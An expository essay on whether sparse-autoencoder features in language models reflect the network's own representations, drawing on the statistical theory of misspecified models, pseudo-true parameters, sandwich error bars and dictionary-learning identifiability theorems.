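# Model misspecification and how far dictionary-learning features can be trusted

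## What does a sparse dictionary assume about a network's activations?

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes one list per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each list is a vector, a point in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the point's position represents. Reading the vector one coordinate at a time mostly fails, because a single coordinate, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things.

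A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, called a latent, has a direction in activation space called its atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. Researchers name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) lists latents that fire for the Golden Gate Bridge, for sycophantic phrases and for Hebrew script.

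Training produces a dictionary whatever the activations are like. In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to untrained language models with random weights, and the SAEs still produced latents that looked interpretable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this result among several examples of methods that give plausible explanations of random networks. A dictionary is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network builds its activations from one. Interpreting the atoms as the network's concepts also requires assuming a model of how activations arise.

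### Directions and superposition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this model to neuroscientists who proposed that brains represent the world sparsely, with only a few signals active at a time. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into sparse sums of learned patterns, and the patterns matched cell activity in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. An SAE breaks down a network's activations in the same way.

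What justifies the move to activations is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it roughly as follows. Let $\rho_j(s)$ be the value of some property $j$ of an input $s$, for instance whether the text is in French. The hypothesis holds for the activation $x(s)$ if there are directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ such that

$$x(s) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho_j(s)\, d_j .$$

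A concept is then a direction, the distance along it is how strongly the concept is present, and concepts combine by addition.

The number of directions may exceed the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks make use of this, which is called superposition. That many directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they interfere. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting onto the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second adds the cosine of the 72° angle between them, which is 0.31. Such errors are tolerable while few features are active at once, and many features can fit because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

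A still smaller case from Shi and colleagues shows how sparsity helps recover features. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A readout that uses the positive part of the activation to estimate the first feature and the negative part to estimate the second is wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% at $p = 0.01$. No linear readout recovers more than half of each feature's variance, however small $p$ is.

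*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) includes sparsity and superposition in its definition of the hypothesis. The definition requires far more directions than dimensions, a small upper bound on the overlap between any two directions, and at most $k$ active directions per activation, with $k$ much smaller than the total number of directions.

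### The model and the loss

As a process that could have generated the data, the hypothesis becomes

$$x = Dz + b + \xi .$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, the entries of the code $z$ are nonnegative and mostly zero, $b$ is a constant offset and $\xi$ is noise. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the same equation, with an approximate equality in place of the noise, as the basic assumption of both dictionary learning and the linear representation hypothesis. The entries of $z$ are the true features, which the experimenter knows in synthetic data but which are hypothetical in a real network.

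An SAE estimates both halves of the product. Its encoder computes a code $\hat z = g(Wx + c)$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, and its decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat x = \hat D \hat z + \hat b$. The standard training loss, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\hat z\|_1 \right].$$

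The squared error penalizes codes that reconstruct the activation poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that preserve nothing about the activation. The second term is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by $\lambda$, and it discourages using many small ones. The atoms also need a fixed length, because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the latents' activations and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

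This loss is a statistical model in disguise, which is why the statistics of wrong models applies to it at all. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, spell out the model, following Olshausen and Field. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, and the prior probability of a code is proportional to $\exp(-\alpha \sum_j z_j)$. The negative logarithm of the code's probability given the activation is then, up to a constant,

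$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz - b\|_2^2 + \alpha \sum_j z_j ,$$

and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the terms of the SAE loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$. Minimising the loss over codes, for a given dictionary, means finding the most probable code under this model. The prior contains no term that links one latent to another, or one token to the next, so the model treats them all as independent. Language is plainly not like that: Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

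SAE variants differ mainly in how they make codes sparse. The L1 version uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a penalty that pushes weak activations to zero but also shrinks strong ones. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and zeroes the rest, without a penalty. BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch, so inputs use $k$ latents only on average, and a complicated input can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, outputs zero below it, and directly penalises the number of active latents. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per input, and its width is the total number of latents.

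### What has to be true for atoms to be features

The first assumption is that features are directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists linear decomposition as its first formal assumption, and notes that researchers usually also assume each component is a concept a person would recognise. But a network could store information in a vector's length, so that a short vector in some direction represents one item and a long vector in the same direction represents another. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence for such features, known as onion features. A dictionary with one atom for that direction would represent the second item as a stronger version of the first.

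A sparse dictionary also assumes that each feature is one-dimensional, a single direction with a single strength. The usual counterexample is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Overwriting the activations in that plane changed the models' answers on two tasks. No single atom can represent such a circle, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) observes that if concepts are treated as directions, recovering the curve can only mean finding a group of atoms whose span contains it. The circle is not conclusive evidence against the assumption, though, because one can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features, as Shi and colleagues note.

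The sparsity assumption can fail when one activation has to represent many things at once. Late in a long conversation, an activation may carry the topic, the tone, who is speaking and what they agreed ten lines earlier. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, a rough count of the concepts needed to explain them, rose steadily with position in the text. A TopK SAE nevertheless uses the same number of active features, $k$, for every token.

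If two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without extra assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. In a corpus where every French text is a contract and every contract is in French, for example, both features might always be active at the same strength $t$. They would then contribute $t(d_1 + d_2)$ to the activation, which one atom along $d_1 + d_2$ reproduces exactly. The merged atom also has a lower L1 penalty, $t\|d_1 + d_2\|$ against $2t$ for the two true atoms, unless the directions coincide. Real cases are rarely this extreme, but Levine remarks that the features of networks do co-occur, whereas the classical theorems of dictionary learning need well-spread combinations.

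The researcher chooses a dictionary's width and L0 without knowing how many true features exist or how many are active at once. Published dictionaries have reached 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the 34 million were live. Shi and colleagues stress that these figures describe the dictionaries and are not counts of features. A wrong setting causes errors even if everything else is right. If forty features are active on a typical token and the SAE can use only twenty latents, some features must be left out or share a latent.

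Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder must still find the right code for each input. Classical sparse coding does this by solving an optimisation problem every time, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model, so the SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass. Mencattini and colleagues warn that this code may be worse than the one the optimiser would find, a shortfall called the amortisation gap.

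A ReLU encoder can fail to find a sparse code that an optimiser would find. In a plane, let $d_1$ point east, $d_2$ north and $d_3$ north-east, and let one feature be active at a time. An optimiser can fit each activation exactly with a single atom. A ReLU latent, however, fires on one side of a straight line. Suppose the latent meant for the third feature is silent at the origin and fires somewhere along $d_3$. Its weights then have a positive product with $d_3$, and because $d_3$ is proportional to $d_1 + d_2$, they also have a positive product with $d_1$ or $d_2$. The latent therefore also fires when the corresponding feature is strong enough. TopK with $k = 1$ avoids this because it compares the latents and keeps only the best match.

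Hindupur and colleagues derive which kinds of features each SAE encoder suits. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit features that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits features that differ in angle, but it assumes that they all need the same number of latents. Choosing an SAE variant therefore means making an assumption about the network, intentionally or not.

### Misspecification and three other faults

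A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. By this strict definition, the dictionary model is almost certainly misspecified for every real network, so it is more useful to ask how large the mismatch is and which uses of the dictionary it affects.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to pose it. An explanation, in its framework, is a simplified stand-in for the network. The researcher fixes a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible stand-ins, a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, and a measure $\Delta$ of how far the stand-in's answer $S_e(q)$ is from the true answer $q^*$. The residual risk is the smallest average error that any member of the class achieves:

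$$\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\Delta\big(q^*, S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

A high value indicates misspecification. The paper suggests that estimating this value for linear features would let researchers bring measurements to the debate over the linear representation hypothesis.

Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary's assumptions are correct, because a wide enough dictionary reconstructs activations well almost regardless of how they arise. With enough atoms around the calendar circle, reconstruction is close to perfect, although the assumption of one-dimensional features is still false. The same dictionary may do badly at other tasks, such as predicting what the network would answer if someone pushed the activation along one of those atoms.

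The paper distinguishes misspecification from three other faults. One is estimation error, which comes from limited data, an unlucky training run or poorly chosen training settings. If a feature is active on only a dozen tokens of the training set, its atom will be noisy, and a larger training set will improve it. More data can't correct misspecification. It only gives a more precise estimate of the parameter value at which the wrong model fits best, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

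Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If features can be active together in the earlier example with three directions, the activation $(1, 1)$ could be the first two features at strength 1, or the third alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$. The L1 penalty selects the third feature because its strength, $\sqrt{2}$, is less than the other two features' total of 2, but nothing in the activation supports that choice. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the recovery of concepts from activations as non-identifiable in general, unless the researcher has auxiliary information. That seems too strong here, because the results it cites concern arbitrary functions from concepts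 to activations. When the function is linear and the codes are exactly sparse and well spread, classical theorems show that the dictionary is determined up to relabelling and rescaling, as Levine notes.

The remaining fault is a mismatch between the estimand, the quantity a procedure estimates, and the claim based on it. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs exactly that width and L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered reasonably good, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Explained variance measures reconstruction, so it doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the features. These activations did come from a sparse dictionary, and they contained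 enough information to recover the features, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initialisations can learn different atoms, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. This disagreement can have several causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists variation between runs under estimation error, but it also attributes sensitivity to design choices to non-identifiability. A misspecified model may also have several best fits of nearly equal quality. Training on more data helps to distinguish these causes only partly, because disagreement caused by a shortage of data should shrink, but any that persists needs another explanation.

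## What does an estimator converge to when its model is wrong?

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Huber worked out in 1967 what value the estimate converges to when the model is wrong. In *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Fortunati, Gini and colleagues credit Akaike with recognising, five years after Huber, that this value brings the model closest to the truth in a standard measure of distance between distributions. White developed the theory further in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) and cautioned that the limit, though well defined, may not be the quantity the researcher wants to know.

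### The closest distribution in the model

Suppose independent observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ come from a density $p_0$, and the model offers densities $p_\theta$, none of which equals $p_0$. Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ with the highest average log-likelihood, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i)$. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)]$ as $n$ grows. The same expectation appears in the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's,

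$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The term $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_0(x)]$ does not involve $\theta$, so maximising the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimising the divergence. The estimate therefore converges to

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

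the pseudo-true parameter. This sketch skips some conditions. The average has to converge for all values of $\theta$ together, not just for each one separately, and the minimum has to be unique.

Fortunati and colleagues give an example in which the data come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, but the model contains only Gaussians. A Gaussian's log-likelihood depends on the data only through their mean and variance, so the pseudo-true Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the Laplace distribution. But values more than four standard deviations from the mean occur about 55 times as often as this Gaussian predicts. The fit is therefore good for a researcher who wants to know the mean and variance, but bad for one who wants to know how often extreme values occur.

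### What the error bars cover

With a finite sample, the estimate $\hat\theta$ scatters around $\theta^*$. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, a set of lecture notes, derives the size of the scatter in a few lines. Write $\ell(x;\theta)$ for $\log p_\theta(x)$. The derivative of the total log-likelihood is zero at $\hat\theta$, and a first-order expansion around $\theta^*$ gives

$$0 \approx \sum_i \nabla \ell(x_i;\theta^*) + \Big[\sum_i \nabla^2 \ell(x_i;\theta^*)\Big](\hat\theta - \theta^*).$$

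The terms $\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta^*)$ average to zero under the true distribution, because $\theta^*$ maximises the expected log-likelihood. By the central limit theorem their sum is approximately normal with variance $nV$, where $V$ is the variance of a single term. The bracket is close to $-nJ$, where $J = -\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nabla^2 \ell(x;\theta^*)]$ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak. Solving for the error gives

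$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; J^{-1} V J^{-1}\big).$$

Statisticians call this covariance the sandwich because $V$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. $V$ equals $J$ when the model is correct, and the formula then reduces to $J^{-1}$, which standard software reports. If the model is wrong, $V$ and $J$ generally differ, so error bars based on $J^{-1}$ have the wrong length.

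The difference can change a conclusion. Buja, Berk and colleagues (*Models as Approximations I*, 2014) regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on several properties of each tract, including how much of it was industrial. With the usual formula, the industrial coefficient was 2.8 standard errors from zero, which would count as a clear association. The sandwich formula nearly doubled the standard error, leaving the coefficient only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

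Sandwich error bars need a large sample to be accurate. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, simulated a regression in which the noise grew with the mean, although the model assumed constant noise. Nominal 95% sandwich intervals contained the target about 93% of the time with 500 observations, but only about 65% with 10.

The confidence interval is for $\theta^*$. It describes how much the estimate would vary if someone drew a new sample from the same distribution and refitted the same model. It does not account for the distance between $\theta^*$ and the quantity the researcher wanted to estimate, however large the sample.

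### A target that depends on where the data lie

A straight line fitted to a curve shows how odd a pseudo-true parameter can be. Let $y = x^2$ exactly, without noise, and let $x$ be uniform on the interval from $a$ to $b$. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = a + b.$$

The best line has slope 1 for $x$ on $[0,1]$, slope 2 on $[0,2]$, and slope 0 on $[-1,1]$, even though the relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in all three cases.

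If two research teams each collect 10,000 points, one on $[0,1]$ and the other on $[0,2]$, their 95% sandwich intervals for the least-squares slope are about $1 \pm 0.006$ and $2 \pm 0.013$. Both intervals are correct, yet they are far apart. Buja and colleagues point out that studies in a meta-analysis can disagree just because their $x$ values are distributed differently. They also prove that, for a given average response at each $x$, the least-squares slope depends on the distribution of $x$ if and only if that response is nonlinear.

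In this example $y$ has no noise, so the lines fitted to two samples from $[0,1]$ differ slightly only because the $x$ values differ. A sample with more points near 1 has a steeper best line. The usual formula for error bars treats the deviations from the line as random noise of constant size, which makes the error bars about a fifth too short here. As a result, the nominal 95% interval covers the target slope only about 88% of the time.

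Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, use this dependence to define misspecification separately for each estimated quantity. A regression quantity is well specified if its value stays the same when the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and response does not. One can check this by giving more weight to some regions of the input space, refitting, and seeing whether the coefficient moves. In the Los Angeles data, the coefficient for a tract's minority population was negative when tracts with low values were given more weight and positive when tracts with high values were. The coefficient from the unweighted regression is a compromise between the two and describes neither kind of tract well.

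Misspecification can go undetected when the inputs cover a narrow range. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval, so a line can pass every diagnostic on the available data and still predict poorly outside that range.

### Bayesian estimates and extra components

A Bayesian analysis updates a prior distribution over the parameters to a posterior, but the posterior generally doesn't reflect doubt about the model itself. The prior gives no probability to anything outside the model, so the data can only shift probability among candidates that are all wrong. In 1966, Robert Berk studied how the posterior behaves as the amount of data grows. Under suitable conditions, it concentrates around the same pseudo-true parameter that maximum likelihood approaches.

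Kleijn and van der Vaart later worked out the posterior's limiting shape. As *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem, a misspecified posterior becomes normal with covariance $J^{-1}/n$, whereas the estimate scatters with the sandwich covariance $J^{-1}VJ^{-1}/n$. The posterior can therefore be far too narrow. In Hoff and Wakefield's simulation with 500 observations, uncorrected 95% posterior intervals contained the pseudo-true slope only 68% of the time. Some statisticians give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ below 1. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) shows that in large samples this widens the posterior as if there were $\alpha n$ observations instead of $n$, but does not move its centre.

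Misspecification has worse consequences when the model can grow. A finite mixture model treats each observation as a draw from one of several component distributions, often Gaussians, and researchers use the number of components to count groups in a population, such as cell types in gene-expression data. Nobile showed in 1994 that the posterior converges to the true number if the components have the right shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow, so the model keeps adding components.

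When a Gaussian mixture model is misspecified, the number of components selected can keep growing with the sample size, because the log-likelihood gain from an extra component grows in proportion to $n$ while the penalty grows only as $\log n$. Suppose one more Gaussian would bring the model closer to the truth by 0.001 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which raises the log-likelihood by about $0.001n$. The Bayesian penalty for its three extra parameters (mean, variance and weight) is roughly $\frac{3}{2}\log n$. With 10,000 observations the gain is 10 and the penalty about 14, so the component is left out. With 100,000 observations the gain is 100 and the penalty about 17, so it is included. If each true group has a Laplace shape, no finite set of Gaussians reproduces it exactly, so a large enough sample will always justify more components. These improve the description of the data, but the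 number of components no longer matches the number of groups.

This is the result in classical statistics that most resembles the case of sparse dictionaries, where researchers also want to interpret the parts, not just fit the data well. The parallel is imperfect because researchers fix an SAE's width in advance, so more data cannot by itself add latents. But extra latents can improve the fit for the same reason extra Gaussians do.

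### Quantities that survive a wrong model

Some estimates come out right even though the model is wrong. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, forces the variance to equal the mean, and real counts usually vary more than that. Harmon and Hoff (2018), in *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals*, use this case as an example. Setting the derivative of the Poisson log-likelihood to zero gives

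$$\frac{1}{\theta}\sum_i y_i - n = 0,$$

so $\hat\theta$ is just the average count, and it converges to the true mean whatever the distribution of the counts, as long as they have a mean. The model's error bars are still wrong. For counts with mean 4 and variance 12, a nominal 95% interval that relies on the Poisson variance covers the mean about 74% of the time, and the sandwich repairs it.

The same thing happens in regression. Gourieroux and colleagues showed in 1984 that for a family of models that includes Gaussian and Poisson regression, the estimates converge to the true parameters as long as the model has the right formula for the average response given the inputs, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong. Econometricians routinely use this method, which they call quasi-maximum likelihood. More generally, Hoff and Wakefield note that exponential-family models, which include the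 Gaussian and the Poisson, reproduce the true averages of the statistics their likelihoods depend on.

In these cases, the estimates can be reliable even when the model is far from right. The Poisson variance can be off by a factor of three, or thirty, and the mean still converges because the equation for $\hat\theta$ holds, on average, under a much weaker assumption than the full model. Trusting an atom despite a wrong dictionary model requires an argument of that kind, which a good overall fit does not provide.

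### The best-fitting dictionary

It is tempting to apply White's theorem to SAEs directly, since the SAE loss comes from a probability model with Gaussian noise and a sparse prior. But the likelihood of a dictionary under that model is a marginal likelihood, which averages over every code that could have produced the activation:

$$p(x \mid D) = \int p(x \mid z, D)\, p(z)\, dz .$$

The SAE loss uses only the one code that the encoder computes for each input, not an average over possible codes. A dictionary that minimises this loss need not give the distribution closest to that of the activations in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so White's theorem is only an analogy here.

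Huber's 1967 results cover M-estimators, the wider class of procedures that minimise the average of a loss over the data. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which the loss is a negative log-likelihood. The average loss approaches the expected loss, and under mild conditions its minimisers approach the minimisers of the expected loss. The loss need not come from a correct model, or from any model. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja and colleagues accordingly treat parametric models as a source of ideas for loss functions and define the target as whatever minimises the expected loss under the actual distribution.

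For an SAE with parameters $\theta = (W, c, \hat D, \hat b)$, activation distribution $P$, width $m$, encoder nonlinearity $g$ and unit-length atoms, the target is

$$\Theta^*(P, \lambda, m, g) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\,\|x - \hat x_\theta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\hat z_\theta\|_1\right].$$

A best-fitting dictionary is the set of atoms in any one member of $\Theta^*$. For a TopK SAE, the number of active latents $k$ replaces the penalty $\lambda$. The phrase "the network's dictionary" leaves out much of what determines $\Theta^*$. The network affects $\Theta^*$ only through $P$, which also depends on the text run through the network, and whoever trained the SAE chose the remaining arguments.

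A dictionary can depend on the data, as the fitted line does. Suppose activations lie along an arc of a circle around the origin, and the dictionary has one atom and no penalty. The best atom points at 15° if the corpus produces activations spread evenly between 0° and 30°, and at 45° if they are spread evenly between 0° and 90°. The network is the same in both cases, and neither angle has any special role in it.

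Like the Poisson mean, the average reconstruction can still be correct when the model is wrong. If training can adjust the decoder's offset $\hat b$ freely, setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $\hat b$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat x] = \mathbb{E}[x]$, so the average reconstruction equals the average activation at any optimum, however the activations arise. This result is of little use, since anyone can compute the average activation without an SAE. I know of no comparable identity for individual atoms.

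### Why the minimiser can miss the truth under the right model

Even if activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions, the best-fitting dictionary can differ from the true one, partly because the fit uses a single code for each input. K-means clustering isolates this effect. Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, place K-means in the same family as sparse coding. Its atoms are the cluster centres, and each code has one active entry, fixed at 1.

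When data come from two equally common normal clusters on a line, centred at $-1$ and $1$ and each with standard deviation 1, maximum likelihood for the correct mixture model converges to the true centres, but k-means converges to about $-1.17$ and $1.17$. K-means assigns each point wholly to the nearer centre, so points from the left cluster that fall right of zero count towards the right-hand centre, and each centre becomes the average of everything on its side. The mixture likelihood avoids this error because it averages over the possible assignments, which the SAE loss does not do.

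The sparsity penalty also changes the target. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja and colleagues give a regression example in which the linear model is correct, but a ridge penalty of strength $c$, which discourages large coefficients, shrinks the target from $\beta_0$ to $\beta_0/(1+c)$. They add that statisticians normally think of penalties as fading to zero as the sample grows. But researchers choose an SAE's $\lambda$ to get the sparsity they want, so its effect remains however many tokens they use.

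In a dictionary, the penalty can rotate atoms as well as shrink codes. Suppose two true features are orthogonal and each is active at strength 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other, with no noise or offset. Suppose also that the dictionary has exactly two atoms and uses the best possible code for every input. When both features are active, the true atoms need a total strength of 2 to rebuild the activation exactly. Tilting each atom slightly towards the other reduces this total by an amount proportional to the tilt. The tilt also causes errors on inputs with one active feature, but those grow only with its square. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss.

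With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best equal tilt for each atom is about 4.6° when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.6° when $p = 0.1$. The tilt is small when features are rarely active together, but the true dictionary is not the minimiser in either case.

The encoder also constrains the dictionary. A dictionary that is best when an optimiser computes the codes may not be best for an encoder that can't reproduce those codes, and training adjusts the atoms to suit the encoder.

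### When there is more than one best fit

$\Theta^*$ always contains many members, because shuffling the latents leaves the loss unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, but a more serious one arises if the activations have no preferred directions. Suppose they follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Rotating all the atoms, along with the encoder's weights and the decoder's offset, then leaves the expected loss unchanged, so every rotation of an optimal dictionary is also optimal. Two training runs could both reach an optimum on unlimited data and still have quite different atoms. Real activations are not this symmetrical, but if several distinct dictionaries had nearly equal losses, the result would look much the same in practice.

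Non-uniqueness also undermines the error bars. The sandwich formula requires a smooth loss and an invertible matrix $J$ at an isolated minimum. A continuous set of equally good dictionaries makes $J$ singular, and so does a latent that never fires, because small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. With TopK, the loss can also jump when a small change in the weights alters which latents are kept. So there is no standard formula for the uncertainty of an SAE's atom, even as an estimate of its pseudo-true counterpart.

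### Guarantees that assume no generative model

Some results on dictionary learning hold without any assumption about how the data arise. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, assume only that signals come from a fixed distribution. They bound the difference between a dictionary's reconstruction error on the training sample and its expected error on new signals. For $d$ dimensions, $m$ atoms, $n$ samples and codes whose L1 norm is at most $\tau$, the bound is of the order of

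$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,m \log(n\tau)}{n}} .$$

They prove a similar bound for codes with at most $k$ active atoms, provided the atoms are close enough to perpendicular. They also prove faster rates of order $1/n$ under some conditions. Gribonval and colleagues extend the approach to many matrix factorisations, including nonnegative matrix factorisation and k-means. *On The Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2014) gives a bound that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ for data of bounded length and a family of sparsity penalties.

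If every dictionary's training loss is within $\eta$ of its expected loss, then the dictionary with the lowest training loss has an expected loss within $2\eta$ of the best achievable. This is because the training loss can understate the chosen dictionary's expected loss by at most $\eta$ and overstate the best dictionary's by at most $\eta$. So a dictionary that reconstructs its training data well will also reconstruct new data well, if the new data come from the same distribution.

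The number of samples required can be large. With 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 atoms, $dm$ is about 270 million, so bringing $\sqrt{dm/n}$ down to 0.1 takes about 27 billion activations, ignoring the logarithm and the unknown constant. Bounds like this usually overestimate the samples needed, so the figure is better evidence of how the requirement grows with width than of how many tokens an SAE needs. The bounds also apply to codes that an optimiser computes, and they don't show whether training finds the dictionary with the lowest loss.

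More importantly, they bound the loss, not the atoms. In the rotationally symmetrical example, two dictionaries with very different atoms have identical losses, so even if $\eta = 0$, a researcher could not predict which one training will return. Results that do locate the atoms have to assume that a sparse dictionary generated most of the data. These include the results in *Sparse and spurious* (2014), which allow for noise and outliers.

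## Under what conditions would the learned features be the network's own?

Even if a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as the dictionary model assumes, a different dictionary might reconstruct them equally well. Several theorems rule this out under conditions on how much the true directions overlap, which features occur together and how large the noise is.

### Finding the codes when the dictionary is known

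The codes are easier to find when the dictionary is already known. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ produce the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$. When each code has at most $k$ nonzero entries, the difference has at most $2k$. The code is therefore unique if the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which requires every set of $2k$ atoms to be linearly independent.

With noise, independence is not enough, because atoms that are almost dependent can produce almost the same activation from very different codes. The restricted isometry property excludes this. A dictionary has the property at order $k$, with constant $\delta_k < 1$, if for every set $J$ of $k$ atoms and every code $z$ on those atoms

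$$(1-\delta_k)\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|D_J z\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_k)\|z\|_2^2 .$$

When $\delta_k$ is small, any $k$ atoms are nearly perpendicular. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within $\varepsilon$, the distance between them is at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$, so the smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the closer the codes must be.

The pentagon's five directions in the plane have $\delta_2 \approx 0.81$, so one active feature at a time is recoverable. Any four of them are linearly dependent, so two active features are not always recoverable. Recovery is much easier in higher dimensions. For a random dictionary, it is possible once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of atoms. With 40 active features out of 4,096, $k\log(m/k)$ is only about 185. But checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the spark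 condition is NP-hard, so nobody can do it exactly for a large one.

### Learning the dictionary as well

When the dictionary is also unknown, there are many more rivals. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Dz = (DM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so $DM$ reconstructs the data as well as $D$ does if the codes can be anything. Sparsity removes most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}$ usually turns a sparse code into a dense one. The exceptions are matrices that only reorder and rescale the atoms, and those are harmless.

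Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is also enough when the dictionary is unknown, given sufficiently varied data. When $k = 2$, activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane and those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in the line along atom 1, so the planes determine that atom's direction. The general proof relies on counting. Any rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of $k$ atoms, so with enough activations from one set of $k$ true atoms, at least $k$ of those activations must also share a set in the rival dictionary. The two sets then span the same subspace, and matching all the subspaces matches the atoms.

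Any sparse method that reconstructs such data exactly, with at most $k$ active latents, has therefore found the true dictionary and codes. This is the best case for reading atoms as features, but one version of the theorem requires $k+1$ random activations from every possible set of $k$ atoms. For 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, that is about $10^{98}$ activations. This number is sufficient but not necessary, and real recovery may need far fewer.

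*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the result to noisy data and showed that not every combination of atoms has to occur. It is enough that each atom is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it, and that a regularity condition on how often atoms appear holds. As few as $m$ combinations can satisfy these conditions. The error in each atom is then at most proportional to the reconstruction error, as long as the reconstruction error stays below a threshold.

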